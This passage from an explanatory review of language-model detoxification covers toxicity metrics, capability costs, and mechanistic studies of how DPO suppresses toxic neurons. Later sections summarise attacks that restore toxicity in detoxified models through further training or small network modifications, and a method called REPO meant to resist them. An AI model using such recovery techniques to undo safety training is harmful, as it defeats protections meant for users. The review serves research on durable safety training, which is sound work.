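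Lower variety can produce part of the fall in toxicity when toxicity is measured as the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If 4% of a model's outputs are toxic, that chance is 64% when the outputs are independent, but only 4% when the model writes the same continuation 25 times. Studies that use this measure should also report the percentage of all outputs that are toxic, which repetition does not affect.

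Llama-2's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 41.7% to 36.3%. Most of this drop probably came from training on a weaker model's writing rather than from detoxification. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary GPT-2 text, its accuracy fell to 37.8% while its toxicity hardly changed. Any study that attributes a loss of ability to detoxification needs a control like this.

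Relevance is harder to measure. A policy that changed the subject after every prompt could still have excellent perplexity and varied wording. Some studies count the words that a continuation shares with the original text, but a good continuation can use entirely different words. Asking people to compare two continuations of the same prompt is more reliable, and Xu and colleagues used this method to find that GeDi strayed from the topic.

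Detoxification can also do damage that human raters don't notice. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, raters found the detoxified models' text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the original model's, with differences of at most 4%. But the model trained with the strictest filter, which removed 78% of the training documents, predicted the last word of 34.9% of passages in a standard test, compared with 50.1% for the unfiltered model. It predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

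### Can a detoxified model still write toxic text?

A low toxicity rate describes what a model usually writes, but the model may still be able to write much worse. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this ability inside GPT-2 medium. Each layer of the network contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the model's internal state, in proportion to how strongly it responds to the text so far. Some of these patterns make swearwords or insults more likely.

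In one study, DPO training on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations lowered a language model's average toxicity score on a difficult set of prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The neurons that promote toxic words were almost unchanged, but they responded less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the region that triggers them. A small modification to the network made these neurons respond again and raised the score to 0.458.

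Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they changed only the 256 neurons most associated with toxicity, giving each the activation level it had after DPO. This produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with the highest share in GPT-2 medium.

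The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the net change was modest. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts away from toxicity, toxicity fell further than with DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two. One would expect a large effect after leaving out every shift towards toxicity, so this result doesn't show that these neurons are the complete mechanism.

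The two studies are compatible, because strengthening the toxic neurons can bring toxicity back even if weakening them was a minor part of how DPO removed it. In both accounts the network still contains the means to produce toxic text, which may be one reason the detoxification of released models is so fragile.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) try to remove a model's ability to produce toxic text. Their method, REPO, trains on the same kind of pairs as DPO but works on the model's internal states. It trains a small classifier to predict from these states whether a token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation, while training the language model to make the two indistinguishable. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

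The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back, both by further training and by methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Models trained with REPO ended less toxic than those trained with DPO in every test on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B. Further training on harmless text had almost no effect on the REPO models. The stronger attempts did bring some toxicity back in GPT-2 medium, so the removal was not complete. Perplexity barely changed, and Gemma-2B's MMLU accuracy stayed at about 42%. Both models are small, and the results cover only the recovery methods that the researchers tried.

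More durable detoxification also makes the classifier's mistakes more durable. If the examples labelled toxic include harmless sentences in AAL or about gay people, a method like REPO would make the model's internal states for those sentences harder to distinguish from its states for other text, and later training might not easily restore the difference. The tests of toxicity, perplexity and general knowledge would not reveal this.

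Removing a model's knowledge of toxic language could also make the model worse at recognising it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a toxicity classifier that used the unfiltered model's internal states had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one that used the most strictly filtered model's internal states. This modest loss matters to anyone building a toxicity reward on a detoxified model's features.
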